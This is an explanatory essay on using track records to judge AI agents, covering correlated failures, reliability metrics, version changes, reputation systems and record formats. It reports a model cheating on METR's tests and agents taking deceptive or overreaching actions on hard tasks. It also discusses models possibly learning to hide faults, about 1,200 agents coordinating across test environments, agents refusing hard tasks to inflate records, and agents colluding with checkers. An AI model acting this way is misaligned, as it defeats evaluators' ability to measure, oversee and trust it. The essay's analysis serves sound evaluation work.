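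One copy of an agent may be a poor check on another's work, because copies tend to fail together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested this in 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. A fixed program scored the results, so no model had to judge them. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed in 90% of the missions in which at least one did.

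Suppose two agents each fail in 10% of missions. If their failures were independent, both would fail in 1% of missions. With the overlap that Bhardwaj and colleagues found, both would fail in about 9.5%, so the second agent would succeed in only about one in twenty of the missions the first failed.

The 90% figure comes from one fairly small model, and some missions may have been too hard for any agent. But sharing a model also contributed, because in all six comparisons the failures overlapped significantly less when the second agent ran on a different model. Choosing that different model from another company made no further significant difference. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) suggests that even different models may fail together because they often receive the same prompt, rely on the same source of evidence and have learned from overlapping training data.

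Copies may also communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August 2026 report by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. The report found that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had contacted and coordinated with one another, so their runs were not independent.

### Ability and conduct

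A success rate usually reflects both whether an agent can do a task and whether it does it in an acceptable way. In June 2026, METR (2026) could not robustly measure the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task does not allow. It detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

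METR expresses ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
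| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The first row uses METR's standard method. The figure in the last row is far beyond what the tests can measure, because the tasks take people at most a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

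A run in which the model cheats is evidence about its conduct, but it reveals little about whether the model could have done the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure may therefore understate the model's ability, and counting it as a success may overstate it. For example, suppose an agent completes 70 of 100 tasks properly, completes 20 by breaking a rule and fails in 10. Its success rate is 70% if the 20 count as failures, 87.5% if they are excluded and 90% if they count as successes. A client can avoid choosing between these figures by recording all three outcomes separately.

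An agent's conduct also depends on how hard its tasks are. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have done so. METR was not aware of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. An agent has little reason to cheat on easy tasks, so a spotless record on them is weak evidence of how it would behave on hard ones.

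METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed worse ones. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to hide them.

By Bayes' rule, a spotless record can make it less likely that a model misbehaves but more likely that it hides misbehaviour. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that a model behaves well, a 15% chance that it misbehaves visibly and a 5% chance that it misbehaves but hides it. A spotless record rules out visible misbehaviour. The chance that the model misbehaves at all falls from 20% to 5.9%, but the chance that it hides its misbehaviour rises from 5% to 5.9%. If hidden misbehaviour is the most dangerous kind, the record is reassuring overall even though it makes the worst case slightly more likely. METR adds that outsiders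 who test a model only before release cannot settle the matter, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Reliability apart from average success

Two agents with the same average success rate can be very different to work with. Suppose one agent always succeeds at the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the rest, while a second has a 60% chance of succeeding at each task. A client can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but the second might fail at any task and has only about an 8% chance of completing a given one five times in a row.

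Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by repeating each task. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, they score its consistency on that task as

(2*p* − 1)²

and average the scores over all tasks. The score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails at a given task, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. With enough attempts, the first agent in the example would score 1 and the second 0.04.

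This is one of twelve measures that Rabanser and colleagues propose. The others include how well an agent still performs when someone rephrases its instructions or a tool stops working, how well its stated confidence matches its results, and how often and how seriously it breaks rules. They applied the measures to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using one set of general research tasks and one set of airline customer service tasks.

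The newer models were much more accurate, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and barely visible ones in general research. Consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Newer models broke fewer rules and judged their own chances of success better on average. In general research, however, their confidence distinguished successes from failures no better than before.

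Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on only two sets of tasks, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general, and they used a language model to identify rule violations. They keep these violations out of the overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't hide them. Otherwise, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would look excellent.

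They also warn that an agent can be consistent and know its own limits while still pursuing goals that its user does not share. An agent that skips the same required step every time is consistent, so high reliability is not proof of good conduct.

### When the agent changes

Pan and colleagues argue that evidence from past tasks goes out of date when an agent's model, instructions or tools change, so someone has to retest whatever the change could affect. Even a small change may make retesting necessary. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component appears to have failed.

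Retesting everything after every change would be expensive, and most updates probably leave most conduct as it was. A client can instead discount the old record, as with a restaurant that may have changed hands. The client in the first row of the opening table thinks there is only a 0.07% chance that the agent cuts corners. Then the operator installs a new model. If there is a 20% chance that the change makes the old record irrelevant and returns the client's estimate to the 10% for an unknown agent, the overall estimate rises to about 2%. That is about thirty times as high as before, but still much lower than for an unknown agent.

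The discount should apply to failures as well as successes. If repairing a fault changed the agent enough to make the failures it caused irrelevant, some of the earlier successes may be irrelevant too, though the operator may want clients to disregard only the failures. Pan and colleagues suggest recording which version was in use each time the agent failed, so that clients can compare its failure rates before and after the repair.

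Some agents change without an update. An agent that stores memories may act differently once its memory contains a misleading entry, and a system that learns from experience can alter its own settings. Pan and colleagues would treat each change that such a system keeps as a new version and retest it.

### What two proposals would record

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev et al., 2026) proposes how clients could use records to choose agents. It defines reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, which is a track record rather than a belief about the agent's type. It defines trust as a private threshold that each client sets for a particular task.

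One proposal describes three ways to build an AI agent's public history. A permanent ledger could list every task with its outcome, cost and deadline. Other agents or organisations could issue signed certificates for particular skills, such as translating legal documents. A score could reflect how the agent worked as well as what it delivered, for example whether it explained its reasoning clearly and followed safety rules. For each completed task, the client would sign a receipt naming the agent, the task, the date and the specification the work met. If someone later found an error, the agent's reputation score would change retroactively.

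Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could inflate its record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Suppose agent A succeeds at 99% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones, while agent B succeeds at 99.5% and 85%. If 95% of A's tasks are easy but only half of B's are, A's overall success rate is about 98% and B's is about 92%. Clients who hire by the overall rate would choose A, the worse agent, and B would have a reason to start refusing hard tasks.

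A malicious client could also damage an agent's record by getting it to follow harmful instructions. Tomašev and colleagues want auditors to distinguish these cases from the agent's own failures, so the record has to include the instructions.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose a separate record, or card, for each kind of work. Each result on a card counts for more if it is recent and if someone checked it thoroughly. In their example, a client needs a security audit of software that handles $10 million in assets and can choose between two agents:

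| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging tasks | 500, with 92% success | 50, with 88% success |
| Security audits | 10 | 30, with 85% success |
| Who checked the audits | Automated scanners | Expert reviewers |

A single overall score would rank agent A higher because of its long debugging record. Chishti and colleagues' system doesn't count the debugging tasks and ranks agent B higher, because it has done more audits and they were better checked. They would let agent A build a security record by doing less important audits under expert review.

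This seems the better choice, but 30 audits are not many. An 85% success rate over 30 tasks has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 68% to 94%. Splitting a record into cards makes each part more relevant but also shorter. If an agent has 300 clean tasks spread evenly over ten kinds of work, each card has only 30, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1% for the whole record to about 9.5% for each card.

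A client who looks only at an agent's record in the same kind of work may miss faults that affect everything the agent does. An agent that invents test results when debugging may well invent them in a security audit. The client could give evidence from other kinds of work less weight instead of none, but somebody would have to find out how well conduct in one kind of work predicts conduct in another.

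Chishti and colleagues have not tested their system. For example, they rank automated tests below expert review but do not say how to measure the difference. One could plant known errors and count how many each method finds. They also note that agents and checkers could collude to approve bad work, and suggest assigning checkers at random.

### Whether authority should grow with the record

Both proposals would give agents with better records more authority. Tomašev and colleagues would limit the value of a little-known agent's transactions and have someone oversee its work, but would let an agent with a strong record work with little intervention.

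Clients have to give a new agent some work to learn anything about it, and a limit on transactions reduces how much they can lose while they learn. Checking everything every agent does could cost more than many tasks are worth. The prospect of more valuable work also gives operators a reason to supervise their agents. Rabanser and colleagues likewise argue that agents need to be more reliable when they have more autonomy. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable without that review.

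The sampling limit suggests how quickly a client could give an agent more authority. Suppose a failed payment loses the whole amount, and the agent has made 300 payments of up to $100 without a failure. If its failure rate is at the upper bound of 1%, the client would lose at most $1 per payment on average. The client could keep that limit on expected losses while allowing payments of up to $1,000 after 3,000 tasks without a failure, and up to $10,000 after 30,000.

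This calculation assumes that the agent is as likely to fail with a large payment as with a small one. An agent that errs only on payments above $1,000 would pass the first stage. So would one whose operator was waiting for enough business to make theft worthwhile, as in Gatta and colleagues' model. Each increase in authority gives the agent a kind of work that its record does not cover, which is when a client most needs evidence.

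A client can reduce this risk by raising the limit in small steps and checking all the first jobs at each new level. But this gives little protection if a single irreversible action could do most of the harm. Tomašev and colleagues therefore would not grant access to sensitive systems, in areas such as healthcare, on reputation alone. Permission would last for only one task and, where appropriate, require a person's approval. They would also revoke an agent's permissions automatically if its reputation score dropped suddenly, but this helps only if someone notices the first failure before it does too much damage.

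Pan and colleagues put less weight on the record. They recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, but restricting its authority as if it were untrusted software. A separate program that the agent cannot change would check each action against what the client has authorised. This protects the client even if the agent's record is misleading, though it works only for limits that someone thought to set in advance.

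A client can reasonably rely on an agent's record when extending its authority over tasks that are frequent, reversible and easy to check, because the client can gather enough relevant evidence and recover if it has misjudged the agent. The record is a poor basis for extending authority over rare and irreversible actions, since even a very long record may contain few of them. Approval by a person or an independent program is worth requiring for those actions.

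### What a useful record should state

Pan and colleagues want a log to link each task to the version of the agent that did it, the information and tools it used, the permissions it had, any human intervention and the final effects. Clients may not need every detail, and some will be confidential, but a summary should let them judge how a worse agent would have done. For an agent that pays invoices, it might look like this:

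| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Same model, instructions, tools and permissions throughout; no stored memories |
| Tasks | 3,000 payments, including 300 above $1,000 |
| Who chose them | The client, in order of arrival; the agent refused none |
| Checks | An outside auditor examined 1,000 payments chosen at random, 100 of them above $1,000 |
| Quality of the checks | The auditor found nine of ten errors planted in advance |
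| Results | Eight wrong payments among the 1,000, none above $1,000; largest loss $400 |
| Conduct | Three payments made without the required approval, listed separately from the errors |
| Signs of a test | All payments were real, and the agent did not know which ones the auditor would examine |
| Independence | Four copies of the agent did the work and could not communicate |
| Who controlled publication | The auditor, without needing the operator's approval |

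The last entry matters because the party being evaluated may influence what outsiders learn. METR explains that it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it asks readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

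From this summary, a client can estimate that the agent gets a little under 1% of payments wrong, allowing for errors the auditor missed. A client who wants the agent to pay only invoices above $1,000 has much less evidence. The auditor examined 100 such payments and found no errors, which puts an upper bound of about 3.3% on the failure rate if the auditor misses one error in ten. If the operator has changed the model since the audit, the client should want a new sample of large payments before relying even on that bound.
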